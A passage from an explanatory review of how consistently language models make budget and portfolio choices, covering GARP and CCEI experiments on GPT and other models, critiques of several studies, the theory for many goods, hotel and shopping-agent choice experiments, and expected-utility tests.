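| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 (34%) | 0.843 (51%) |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 (48%) | 0.908 (32%) |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.698 (88%) | 0.871 (33%) |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 (49%) | 0.780 (55%) |

With the prices turned around, the model was no more consistent in the social version than a random chooser. Its response to prices also weakened. The correlation between relative quantities and relative prices was −0.05 for risk, −0.12 for time, −0.50 for food and +0.27 for the social version, so in the social version the model tended to give relatively more to whichever person was more expensive to pay. With the list of bundles, the correlations were between −0.50 and −0.59, and the model chose the two ends of the list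 more often than it had chosen such extreme splits before.

People stayed more consistent than the model under both changes. Averaged over the four versions, their CCEI fell by about 0.03 when the researchers turned the prices around and by about 0.01 when they offered the list. The second drop is too small to distinguish from chance, although the list significantly reduced people's consistency for risk and time when the researchers tested each version separately. The model's CCEI fell by about 0.15 in both variations. People scored about 0.95 with the prices turned around and 0.96 with the list, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for the model. Because people chose from the same 11 bundles, their results also show that the list was not too coarse for a consistent chooser.

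The drop occurred even though the model could convert the prices. Before the choices began, the researchers asked it what 90 points would return at 1.25 points per dollar, and it correctly answered $72. They repeated the comprehension questions 25 times in every condition and found no misunderstandings. But the published sample answers suggest that the wording changed the model's choices. At $0.80 per point today and $0.20 per point in a month, it put 75 points on today. When the same returns were written as 1.25 and 5 points per dollar, it put only 40 points on today.

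Those two answers come from different conditions, which are scored separately, so they don't count as a contradiction. A model could have different tastes under each wording and still score 1 on both. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower because its choices under the new wording contradicted one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have fallen back on common phrases such as "50-50 split", but splitting the points evenly in every round would have given a perfect score. So would dividing the points in proportion to the printed prices without converting them. At 1.25 and 5 points per dollar, this mistaken version of the earlier rule puts 20 points on the first good and 80 on the second, which buys $16 of each. Always buying equal amounts is consistent with maximising the smaller of the two amounts. The low scores therefore suggest that the model did not follow any one rule from round to round.

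Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 did not significantly change the model's consistency, its response to prices or its average tastes, although the estimated tastes varied more from run to run. Chen and colleagues also told the model to act as a female or male decision maker, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, and an Asian or African American person. None of these roles significantly changed the scores or the estimated tastes.

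The researchers see this as reassuring evidence that the quality of the model's decisions doesn't depend on the user's background. But the roles may not have influenced the answers at all. In the snack experiment described in the previous section, second graders violated GARP more often than undergraduates, whereas the model was as consistent in the role of a young child as in any other.

### A repetition with four newer models

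Two members of the original team, Tracy Xiao Liu and Songfa Zhong, later joined another group to repeat the experiment with newer models. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They repeated only the risk and social versions. Each model again completed 100 runs of 25 rounds, at its developer's default temperature.

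In the main condition, the researchers asked one question at a time and left the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. They then put all 25 questions into a single prompt. In another condition, they again asked one question at a time but offered a list of 21 ways to divide the points. The table gives the mean CCEI for each condition.

| Model | Risk: one at a time | Risk: all at once | Risk: list | Social: one at a time | Social: all at once | Social: list |
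|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent than the people in the 2023 experiment, and neither change of format made them much less consistent. The small models were less reliable. Llama was less consistent than people in the risk version, even under the main condition. With all 25 questions in one prompt, Qwen's score for risk fell almost to the 0.72 that random choosers averaged in the original experiment.

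Wang and colleagues suggest that asking for all the decisions in a single prompt gives a model less support for reasoning step by step. This is a reason not to ask a small model for a long batch of decisions at once. The single prompt doesn't test consistency without memory, because a model that writes 25 answers in one response can still build on its earlier ones.

The instruction to maximise payoff may have contributed to the perfect scores in the risk version, but it can't be the main reason for GPT-4o's high score. Wang and colleagues told the models to find solutions that "maximize your payoff" and said that one round, picked at random, would determine the payoff. A model that takes this to mean the highest expected payoff should put every point on the asset with the higher return, which automatically satisfies GARP. When the researchers removed the payment rule and asked for the solutions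 the model liked most, GPT-4o's CCEI for risk fell by only 0.004.

Multiplying both returns by the same number should not affect whether choices satisfy GARP, because it leaves all comparisons between bundles unchanged. But Qwen became less consistent as the stakes rose. Its CCEI for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802 as the researchers multiplied the returns by 10, 100 and 1,000. In the social version, it fell from 0.994 to 0.935 at the largest stakes. The other three models showed no such pattern.

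The 2023 and 2025 experiments used different lists of options, so they give only indirect support for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that progress from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o has removed the harm done by such lists. The 2023 list showed payoffs and left out the returns, so the model had to compare pairs such as ($72, $2) and ($64, $4). The 2025 list showed points, such as (90, 10) and (80, 20), and the prompt stated the returns next to them. A model that had already decided to put 80 points in asset A could look for that number in the list. GPT-4o may well be better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at choosing among payoffs, but the 2025 experiment didn't test this.

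The researchers also did not test the newer models with prices stated the other way around, a change that had lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to that of a random chooser in the social version. The newer models' high scores therefore come from prompts that state prices in the form that GPT-3.5-Turbo had also handled well.

### Do expert roles make a model less consistent?

Wang and colleagues also gave their four models personal characteristics and occupations. The prompt for a mathematician, for example, listed the tasks that mathematicians perform at work. None of the 112 comparisons with the main condition showed a significant change in the CCEI.

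Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a very different result for o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Wen gave the model different opening instructions to create a basic agent, a biotechnology expert and an economist, and had each complete 100 runs of 25 budget choices between two products. The average CCEI was 0.916 for the basic agent, 0.127 for the biotechnology expert and 0.298 for the economist. Wen concludes that specialised agents give up general economic rationality to follow the priorities of their field.

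Wen's counts of GARP violations don't support Andrews's claim that Wen shows expert roles substantially reduce compliance. The basic agent had 99 violations, the biotechnologist 88 and the economist 100, so the basic agent was already failing almost every time. Only the CCEI fell in the expert roles. Wen also lists a "new" basic agent with 70 violations and a CCEI of 0.85, so two agents with no special expertise differed considerably.

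There are stronger reasons to doubt the scores. Wen reports that GPT had 3 violations in 100 runs of the 2023 experiment and an average CCEI of 0.873, whereas Chen and colleagues reported at least 0.997 in every version. Wen's two figures are also inconsistent with each other. Even if three runs had scored 0, the other 97 would have scored 1, so the average could not have been below 0.97. The biotechnologist's score of 0.127 is also far below the 0.72 of a random chooser. Being distracted by laboratory safety might make a model's purchases erratic, but a score so much worse than random would require something more systematic.

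One possible cause is a confusion between prices and returns. The documentation of *PyGAAMAS*, a software project hosted on a server of the French research laboratory LIRIS, describes a test with this problem. The researchers ran the 25-round investment task 30 times with each of several models, at temperature 0. They report a perfect CCEI of 1 for GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Another version of DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.15 and 0.83, and Llama 3 scored between 0.2 and 0.74.

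The formula in the documentation calculates a bundle's cost by multiplying the points on each asset by that asset's return. This treats the return as a price, although an asset with a higher return is cheaper. Suppose assets A and B have returns of 0.8 and 0.2 in one round and 0.2 and 0.8 in the next, and a model puts 80 points on the better asset each time. It earns $64 from A and $4 from B in the first round, and the reverse in the second. At the first round's true prices, the second bundle would have cost 325 points, which the model couldn't have afforded. It couldn't have afforded the first bundle in the second round either, so its choices are consistent.

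Using the first round's returns, however, the formula values the first choice at 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 and the second at 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32, so the model seems to have passed up a cheaper bundle. The same happens in the next round, so the two choices seem to contradict each other, and the CCEI is 32/68, or about 0.47. A model that always put 50 points on each asset would score 1. If the researchers scored the models in this way, a low score may mean only that a model invested more where the return was higher, and a perfect score may mean that it ignored returns.

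The same mistake could produce scores as low as Wen's, especially for an agent that put all its points on the better option. Wen doesn't describe the scoring in enough detail to tell whether this happened. Until someone repeats the experiment and publishes the individual choices, Wang and colleagues' null result is the better evidence about occupational roles, although it comes from other models and may not hold for o1-mini.

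### Which models remain untested?

The experiments with usable scores cover five models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The newest is the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. None of the experiments in this section included a Claude or Gemini model. The reasoning models o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 appear only in the two experiments with doubtful scores, so there is no good evidence on whether models are more consistent in this task when they write out their reasoning.

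No one appears to have published a two-good budget test of a model from late 2025 or 2026. In an August 2026 review of the evidence, Andrews cited three tests of GARP on language models: the 2023 experiment, Wen's, and Seror's *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), which concerns moral choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5-Turbo and may well handle prices in either form. This would be easy to check, because the original prompts are public and a full set of 100 runs takes only 2,500 short answers for each pair of goods.

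## What changes with three or more goods?

Adding goods makes the GARP test easier to pass, even though a chooser with twenty goods has more trade-offs to weigh than a chooser with two and so might be expected to make more mistakes. With enough goods, almost any set of purchases passes. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove this in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* and estimate how quickly it happens.

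They use a measure that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991. For GARP, Selten's Area is the share of all possible ways of spending the budgets that would satisfy the axiom. An Area near 1 means that almost any pattern of spending would pass. If a random chooser is equally likely to pick any division of each budget, the Area is also the chance that the chooser passes, which equals one minus the power that Bronars's simulations estimate.

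In Crawford and Tian's illustration, a chooser faces two budgets. With two goods, the Area is 40/49, or about 0.82. Adding a third good raises it to about 0.95, so GARP rules out 5% of the possible choices, down from 18%.

### Why random choices stop conflicting

In the rice and beans example, the two purchases conflict only if the chooser spends less than a third of its money on the cheaper good both times, as one random chooser in nine does. Now suppose the shop sells ten grains and ten pulses. Every grain costs 1 and every pulse costs 2 in the first round, and the prices are reversed in the second. The purchases now conflict only if the chooser spends less than a third of its money on the cheaper kind both times. But a random division among twenty goods usually gives each kind about half the money, much as twenty coin tosses produce about ten heads. The cheaper kind gets less than a third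 about 6.5% of the time, and this happens in both rounds for only about one random chooser in 240.

The general argument compares two kinds of average. Take two rounds with the same budget. For each good, let *w* be its share of spending in the second round, and let ρ be its price in the first round divided by its price in the second. The first bundle is revealed preferred to the second if

ρ₁*w*₁ + ρ₂*w*₂ + … ≤ 1,

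with one term for each good. The left side is what the second bundle would have cost in the first round, as a fraction of the budget. It is an average of the price ratios, weighted by how the chooser spent its money.

The price ratios for any one good multiply to 1 around a cycle of purchases, because each round's price appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator. Crawford and Tian show that if relative prices differ between the rounds, the unweighted average of the ratios across goods must exceed 1 for at least one comparison in the cycle. With the grains and pulses, half the ratios are 2 and half are ½, so the average is 1.25. The weighted average can be below 1 only if the chooser concentrated its spending on goods with low ratios. When there are many goods, very few of the possible ways to divide spending are concentrated enough on those goods.

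For *T* rounds and *K* goods, this reasoning leads to the bound

*A*(*K*) ≥ 1 − *C*(*T*) exp(−*cK*),

where *A*(*K*) is the Area, *C*(*T*) is the number of possible cycles among *T* rounds, and *c* is a positive constant that does not depend on *K*. The bound needs two assumptions. The price ratios must stay within fixed limits however many goods the experimenter adds. Every possible cycle must also contain a comparison whose average ratio exceeds 1 by at least some fixed amount, so relative prices can't become almost identical across rounds as the number of goods grows.

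The bound is loose when there are few goods, since *C*(*T*) is already about a million for ten rounds. A second proof, which uses the Afriat inequalities, replaces *C*(*T*) with *T*(*T* − 1), or 90 for ten rounds, but its exponent has a less favourable constant. Neither proof implies that every extra good weakens the test. For example, if the shop with rice and beans also sold salt at the same price in both rounds, exactly one random chooser in nine would still fail.

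The size of the effect also depends on how random choice is defined. The Area gives equal weight to every division of the budget, and when there are many goods, most divisions spread the money widely. An erratic chooser might instead spend everything on one good picked at random. This chooser would buy from the more expensive kind in both rounds, and so violate GARP, one time in four, whether the goods were ten grains and ten pulses or only rice and beans. An experimenter who doesn't know whether a language model will spread its budget or concentrate it should simulate both kinds of random chooser.

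### More budgets and better prices

Crawford and Tian simulated random choosers at prices with about the same spread as in supermarket records from 2,100 Denver-area households. With ten rounds, more than 95% of the choosers passed once there were 11 goods. That threshold rose only to 15 goods with 20 rounds and to 20 goods with 50 rounds.

Smaller price differences help more, because the budget sets then overlap in ways that make contradictions more likely. With 25 rounds, the Area for supermarket prices reaches 0.9 at 14 goods. Halving the spread of the prices on a logarithmic scale raises this to 42 goods. But small price differences also limit how serious a violation can be. If the budget is constant and no price is ever more than 10% below its level in another round, every chosen bundle costs at least 90% of the budget in every round, so the CCEI is at least 0.9 however erratic the choices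 are.

Crawford and Tian also tried a common laboratory design, in which the experimenter draws budgets at random but discards those that could buy only small amounts of every good. Chen and colleagues used a similar rule to test GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 0.1% of their random choosers passed with two goods and 25 rounds. With 20 goods and 25 rounds, 60% of Crawford and Tian's random choosers passed. The design still detects random choice much better than supermarket prices do, since 99% passed at those prices.

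An adaptive design, in which the experimenter sets each new budget so that the chooser can just afford its previous bundle, did worse than drawing prices at random. With ten goods, its Area was 0.97, compared with 0.77 for random prices. Crawford and Tian explain that a large change in relative prices can move the next budget so far outwards or inwards that it crosses fewer of the others.

Another remedy is to assume that the goods fall into groups, such as food and clothing, and that preferences within a group don't depend on what the chooser buys outside it. GARP must then hold within each group as well as overall. For 24 goods and ten rounds, assuming six groups of four reduces the Area from 0.9996 to at most 0.07. But a failure no longer shows that the choices are inconsistent. Someone who wants more butter only when they buy more bread will fail if bread and butter are in different groups.

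A high score over many goods and few budgets is therefore weak evidence that a language model is consistent. But Crawford and Tian's theorem assumes a fixed number of rounds, and a model can answer thousands of questions without tiring as human participants do. Suppose an experimenter poses each of the two grain and pulse budgets 50 times, always in a new session. The answers violate GARP if at least one answer at each set of prices spends less than a third of the money on the cheaper kind. About 93% of random choosers would fail this test, compared with 0.4% when each budget appeared once. Andrews likewise argues that the large number of questions needed for a thorough test is an obstacle with people but may be an advantage with models.

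If the record is long enough, a model that makes one mistake in a thousand answers will eventually violate GARP. The Houtman-Maks index is less sensitive to occasional mistakes than the CCEI, but it is hard to compute exactly for large records. Experimenters could instead compute it for random subsets of the answers.

### How people do with three securities

The best human benchmark comes from Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Ambiguity Aversion in a Portfolio Choice Experiment*. Participants divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out only if a particular state occurred. They knew the probability of one state but not of the other two. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, checked the choices of 154 participants, each of whom had faced 50 budgets. Only 20, or 13%, satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870.

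These people look much less consistent than the participants in the two-good experiment of 2023, whose average CCEI was at least 0.963 in every version. The third security may not be the reason, because 50 rounds contain 1,225 pairs of purchases that could conflict, compared with 300 for 25 rounds, and the unknown probabilities made the decisions harder. The task is still demanding for a model, since few people pass it and a random chooser would almost certainly fail.

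No one appears to have given a language model this task, or any other that involves dividing a budget among three or more goods at varying prices. The high scores with two goods may not carry over. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 decisions between two assets, and found no correlation between their scores and the consistency of their meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. When another 302 customers completed three budget tasks about risk, sharing and food, their scores on the different tasks were moderately correlated. So people's consistency in one experiment predicts their consistency in a similar experiment better than it predicts their consistency in a shop.

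### Moral questions with prices

The closest thing to a GARP test of language models in more than two dimensions concerns opinions. In October 2024, Seror asked 39 models to rate their agreement with five moral statements, using whole numbers from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society. In the first round, models could answer freely. In each of the next 160 rounds, they had to choose from a list of 100 sets of answers, all of which met a limit that worked like a budget.

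One such limit required twice the first answer plus the other four answers to equal 12. To agree one point more with the first statement, a model had to give up two points of agreement elsewhere. Economists can assume that more of a good is better, but a model that half agrees with a statement wouldn't prefer to agree as much as possible. Seror therefore counted some answers down from 5 instead of up from 0. The 32 ways of choosing which answers to count down, combined with five sets of prices, gave the 160 rounds. If a model's free answers already lay within a limit, Seror switched to the opposite starting point so that the model would always have a reason to use its whole budget.

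No model came close to satisfying GARP. The CCEI scores that Seror reports range from 0.167 to 0.417, so he compares the models with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of the simulated choosers. Two of these, Claude 3 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored higher than 99%.

If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 95% level, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven passes. But five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, scored so low that at least 95% of their random counterparts did as well or better. Ties may explain some of these results, because the scores take few distinct values. Still, the results at both extremes suggest that habits unrelated to moral preferences could raise one model's score and lower another's. Passing had little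 to do with a model's size or capability. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 passed, but Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

The lists themselves lowered the scores. Each limit allows 521 sets of answers, but the lists included only 100 of them, so the set a model would have chosen from all 521 was missing about four times in five. This could have forced even a perfectly consistent model to make choices that seem to contradict one another. Seror therefore treats the scores as a lower bound on the models' consistency. Simulating a consistent chooser with the same lists would show how much they lowered the scores.

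Seror also estimated the seven passing models' ideal answers to each question. They all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5, and Seror concludes that the models' moral stances are mostly neutral. However, random answers would also tend to produce estimates near the midpoint, because the design treats agreement and disagreement symmetrically. The small Llama 3.2 model answered 0 to every question in the free round, but its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that the model may have censored its free answers, but choosing largely at random in the later rounds would have produced the same discrepancy.

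### What is a hotel view worth to a model?

Most research on how models spend money has them choose one item from several instead of dividing a budget, but the studies do vary three or more attributes at once, usually including price. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes this literature as fragmented and lists the consistency of models' choices across settings and prompts as still an open question.

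Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, told models that they made all decisions for a user and gave them 240 choices between two hotel rooms. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers then fitted a logit model, which gives each room a value *V* by adding up weighted attributes, and sets the probability of choosing room A over room B at

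exp(*V*_A) / (exp(*V*_A) + exp(*V*_B)).

If a feature adds *b* to a room's value and each extra dollar of price subtracts *d*, the implied willingness to pay for the feature is *b*/*d*. The table gives these amounts in Hong Kong dollars, next to those from a 2015 study of people.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
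| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

One set of weights explained Gemini's choices well, with a fit of 0.92 on a scale where 0 means that the attributes explain nothing. The fit was lower for GPT-4o (0.80) and Llama (0.63). Four smaller models did so badly that the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. These models often chose the first room whatever it offered, and some of the weights estimated for them implied a preference for higher prices.

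The logit model can fit well even if the choices violate GARP, because its random term can account for any choice that contradicts the others. Each of the 480 rooms appeared in only one pair, so no chain of choices could lead back to the same room. Testing for contradictions between pairs would require an added assumption, such as that every guest prefers more amenities and a lower price.

The estimates also depend on how price enters the formula. Reusens and colleagues assumed that every extra dollar matters equally. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that book hotels, compares this assumption with two alternatives. One assumes that equal percentage increases matter equally, and the other estimates a separate effect for each tenth of the price distribution. GARP doesn't require choosing a formula for price, which is a reason to prefer it when the experimenter can use budgets.

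Some of the hotel results do suggest inconsistency. Llama and Gemini both tended to choose whichever room was listed first. The estimates imply that first place was worth about HK$960 to Llama and HK$100 to Gemini. This is a position bias, because the order of the list makes no difference to the guest. Llama's valuation of club access also fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 when the researchers shortened its description. They warn that hotels could exploit this by describing a feature at length. But the shorter version also left out the breakfast and evening cocktails, so part of the fall may be a sensible response to a less attractive offer.

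The effects of changing the user's profile should be interpreted similarly. When the prompt described a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. When it described a business traveller whose company would pay for everything, Gemini's implied valuation of club access rose to HK$92,562, almost 30 times the price of the most expensive room. This valuation is *b*/*d*, and it is so large because price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices, which left *d* close to zero. Ignoring the price is reasonable if someone else is paying and has asked for comfort.

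### Shopping agents and randomised prices

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy one item from each page of eight. They made about 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, randomising the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, promotional labels and positions. All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products. For a product with a small market share, a 1% rise in price reduced purchases by about 1.6% for Claude and GPT-4.1 and by about 2.2% for Gemini. These figures are similar to estimates for human shoppers.

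A product's position on the page strongly affected how attractive it was to the models. In the researchers' formula for Claude, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's value, while each unit increase in the logarithm of price subtracted 1.623. A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could therefore have multiplied its price by exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, without making it less attractive. The multiplier was about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. The effect also remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data, so it did not come from difficulty in reading the page.

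A simpler test offers otherwise identical products at different prices. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest item about 9% of the time when the discount was small. Older models did worse, and with a 1% discount, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed more than 63% of the time. Models made fewer errors when the discount was larger. Overlooking a 1% saving wastes little of the client's money on one purchase, so such a small violation would barely lower the CCEI.

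Other work has found wide differences between models. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), seven models chose between two identical products. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B almost never bought the more expensive one when it cost 10% more. Claude Haiku bought it 18% of the time at that price difference, but never when it cost 30% more. Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B barely responded to price. An average score across models would hide these differences.

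The newest experiment suggests that the instructions matter as much as the model. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) showed models pictures of shop shelves. When the prompt only asked for a product of a certain type, the models hosted by outside companies could read the prices on at least 99% of shelves, but chose according to the product. When the prompt described a shopper on a budget, all three bought less of a product as its price rose. Two of them, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, were about as sensitive to price as people. Across 1,851 published estimates for people, sales fall by an average of 2.62% for each 1% rise in price.

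A model can ignore prices and still choose consistently. A utility function that depends only on the product would explain this, as long as leftover money has no value to the model. Buying the more expensive of two identical items is a mistake only if saving money matters, and a prompt that never mentions a budget leaves that unclear. Experimenters can make it clear by telling the model that the user keeps any money it doesn't spend.

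With that instruction, shopping pages could properly test revealed preference even though the model buys only one item at a time. Suppose a model buys lamp A at $30 when lamp B costs $25, but on another page buys B at $28 when A costs $27. The first choice implies that it prefers A at $30 to B at $25, which it must prefer to B at $28. The second implies that it prefers B at $28 to A at $27, which it must prefer to A at $30. The two choices form a cycle. With eight products, an experimenter could also look for longer cycles if the ratings and labels stayed the same from page to page. Allouah and colleagues varied these along with the prices, so relatively few of their pages can be compared in this way.

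## What does expected utility require of portfolio choices, and has any model been shown to meet it?

GARP also applies to choices with uncertain returns if each good is a state-contingent security, an asset that pays one unit if a named state of the world occurs and nothing otherwise. A bundle of these securities, or portfolio, determines how much money the chooser will receive in each state. The 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo used two such securities.

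But GARP does not depend on how likely the states are. Suppose two states are equally likely and a chooser with 100 to spend buys (20, 40) at prices (1, 2). This satisfies GARP, as any single purchase does. Yet (40, 20) offers the same even chances of 20 or 40 and costs only 80. For the full 100, the chooser could have bought (50, 25), which offers even chances of 25 or 50. This portfolio first-order stochastically dominates the chosen one, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of receiving any given amount or more, and a higher chance for some amounts.

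The chooser could repeat this mistake indefinitely without violating GARP. Someone who always spends 20% of the budget on the first security and 80% on the second would buy this bundle, and a utility function can explain those fixed shares at any prices. If the chooser doesn't know the odds, the shares may not be a mistake, because they maximise expected utility for someone who has logarithmic utility and believes the second state has an 80% chance of occurring. A test of expected utility therefore has to account for what the chooser knows about the odds.

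People do buy dominated portfolios. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) analysed the choices of 3,724 people who had each divided 25 budgets between two equally likely securities. Many of those with a CCEI of 1 had chosen at least one dominated portfolio. Only five people's choices exactly fit expected utility with risk aversion, meaning a concave utility function for money.

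### Four requirements, each stricter than the last

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, separate the ways in which a chooser can fall short of expected utility. They use the three-security experiment by Ahn and colleagues that the previous section described. Participants knew that state 2 had a probability of 1/3, but about states 1 and 3 they knew only that the two shared the remaining 2/3. Dembo and colleagues test four requirements:

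- Some utility function explains the choices. This is GARP.
- The utility function respects stochastic dominance under several sets of probabilities. It must treat states 1 and 3 alike, since nothing distinguishes them, and it must respect the odds that the chooser knows. For example, 30 in states 1 and 3 and 20 in state 2 must beat 20 in states 1 and 3 and 30 in state 2, because the chance of receiving 30 is 2/3 instead of 1/3. The chooser may still act as if states 1 and 3 divided their 2/3 differently from one choice to the next.
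- The utility function respects stochastic dominance under one set of probabilities, with 1/3 for each state. Only the three amounts can matter, not which state pays which.
- The choices maximise expected utility, with the same probabilities and the same utility function for money in every round.

Each requirement has its own score, calculated like the CCEI by shrinking every budget until the chosen bundles meet the requirement. When all states are equally likely, the dominance test counts a chosen bundle as revealed preferred to another if the chooser could have afforded the other bundle or any rearrangement of its amounts. Buying (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) fails this test because the bundle costs 100, while its rearrangement (40, 20) costs only 80. The dominance score is therefore 0.80. The expected-utility score is also 0.80, since someone with logarithmic utility and 80 to spend would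 buy (40, 20), which is just as good as (20, 40).

For longer records, Dembo and colleagues calculate the expected-utility score by checking whether a finite set of linear inequalities has a solution. The unknowns are the utilities of particular amounts of money. Their method does not assume that the chooser is risk-averse.

### Choices that fit no single set of probabilities

Dembo and colleagues give an example in symbols of two purchases that satisfy GARP but conflict with any single set of probabilities in this experiment. In a numerical version, a chooser buys (20, 30, 10) for 180 at the prices (2, 3, 5), and (10, 30, 20), also for 180, at the prices (5, 3, 2). Each bundle would have cost 210 at the other round's prices, so neither is revealed preferred to the other and GARP holds.

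In the first round, the chooser bought more of the security for state 2 than of the one for state 1, although the state 2 security was more expensive. Swapping the two amounts would have given (30, 20, 10) for only 170. If state 1 were at least as likely as state 2, the swap would also have given at least as good a chance of the higher payoff. The first purchase therefore makes sense only if state 1 is less likely than state 2, which has a probability of 1/3. By the same reasoning, the second purchase makes sense only if state 3 has a probability below 1/3. Both conditions cannot hold, because the probabilities of states 1 and 3 must add up to 2/3.

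The purchases do fit a cautious chooser who judges each portfolio by its worst case. Suppose this chooser thinks state 1 could have any probability from 2/9 to 4/9, with state 3 taking the rest of the 2/3. In the first round, the worst case gives state 3 a probability of 4/9, because that state pays only 10. In the second, it gives state 1 a probability of 4/9 for the same reason. If each unit of money up to 15 adds 1.25 to utility and each further unit adds 1, both purchases are among the best available. Economists call this caution ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones.

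The first two scores for this pair of purchases are 1. The last two are 170/180, or about 0.94, because the cheaper rearrangement costs 170. The whole drop comes from requiring one set of probabilities.

### How people scored

Only one of the 20 participants who satisfied GARP also respected dominance under several sets of probabilities, and nobody met either of the two stricter requirements exactly. The table shows how many people came close.

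| Requirement | Score above 0.85 | Score above 0.90 | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance, several sets of probabilities | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |
| Dominance, one set | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |

The participants did better on GARP itself. Three quarters of them had a CCEI of at least 0.924, and the distribution that Dembo and colleagues report implies an average of at least 0.92. That average conflicts with the 0.870 that Aguiar and Kashaev calculated from the same experiment, and it would be harder for a model to beat.

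Everyone who violated GARP also had at least one pair of purchases that conflicted directly, so nobody's violations consisted only of longer cycles.

The separate scores can show that a low expected-utility score comes from caution rather than erratic choice. One participant bought nearly equal amounts for states 1 and 3 almost every time, which removes any dependence on the unknown odds. This person scored 0.943 on GARP and 0.928 on dominance under several sets of probabilities, but only 0.660 on expected utility. For 80 of the 154 participants, the expected-utility score was further below the dominance score than the dominance score was below perfect.

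Dembo and colleagues also checked whether the looser requirement simply gives any chooser a higher score. They simulated choosers whose random choices matched the participants' dominance scores under one set of probabilities. Allowing several sets raised the real participants' scores more than the simulated choosers' scores, as one would expect if many participants disliked unknown odds.

In a companion experiment, 168 other people knew that all three states had a probability of 1/3. Their scores on GARP and expected utility were statistically indistinguishable from those of the first group. But the gap between their dominance and expected utility scores was only about a fifth of the gap between a perfect score and their dominance score. So when people know the odds, they fall short of expected utility mostly because they contradict themselves or buy dominated portfolios.

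### An axiom for beliefs and tastes together

An experimenter may not know how likely a chooser thinks each state is. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found the exact condition under which some beliefs and a concave utility function can explain a list of portfolio choices. They call it the strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility, or SARSEU.

Write *x*ₜ(*s*) for the payoff that the chooser bought for state *s* in round *t*, and *p*ₜ(*s*) for the price of that state's security. Make a list of pairs of payoffs, with *x*ₜ(*s*) on the left of each pair and *x*ₜ′(*s*′) on the right, such that:

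- the left payoff in every pair is larger than the right one;
- each state appears as often on the left as on the right;
- each round appears as often on the left as on the right.

SARSEU requires that for every such list, the product of the price ratios is at most 1:

Π *p*ₜ(*s*) / *p*ₜ′(*s*′) ≤ 1.

In words, once beliefs and budgets cancel out, a chooser can't have bought the larger payoffs at the higher prices. The reason lies in how someone who maximises expected utility divides a budget. If the chooser buys some of every security, then in each round

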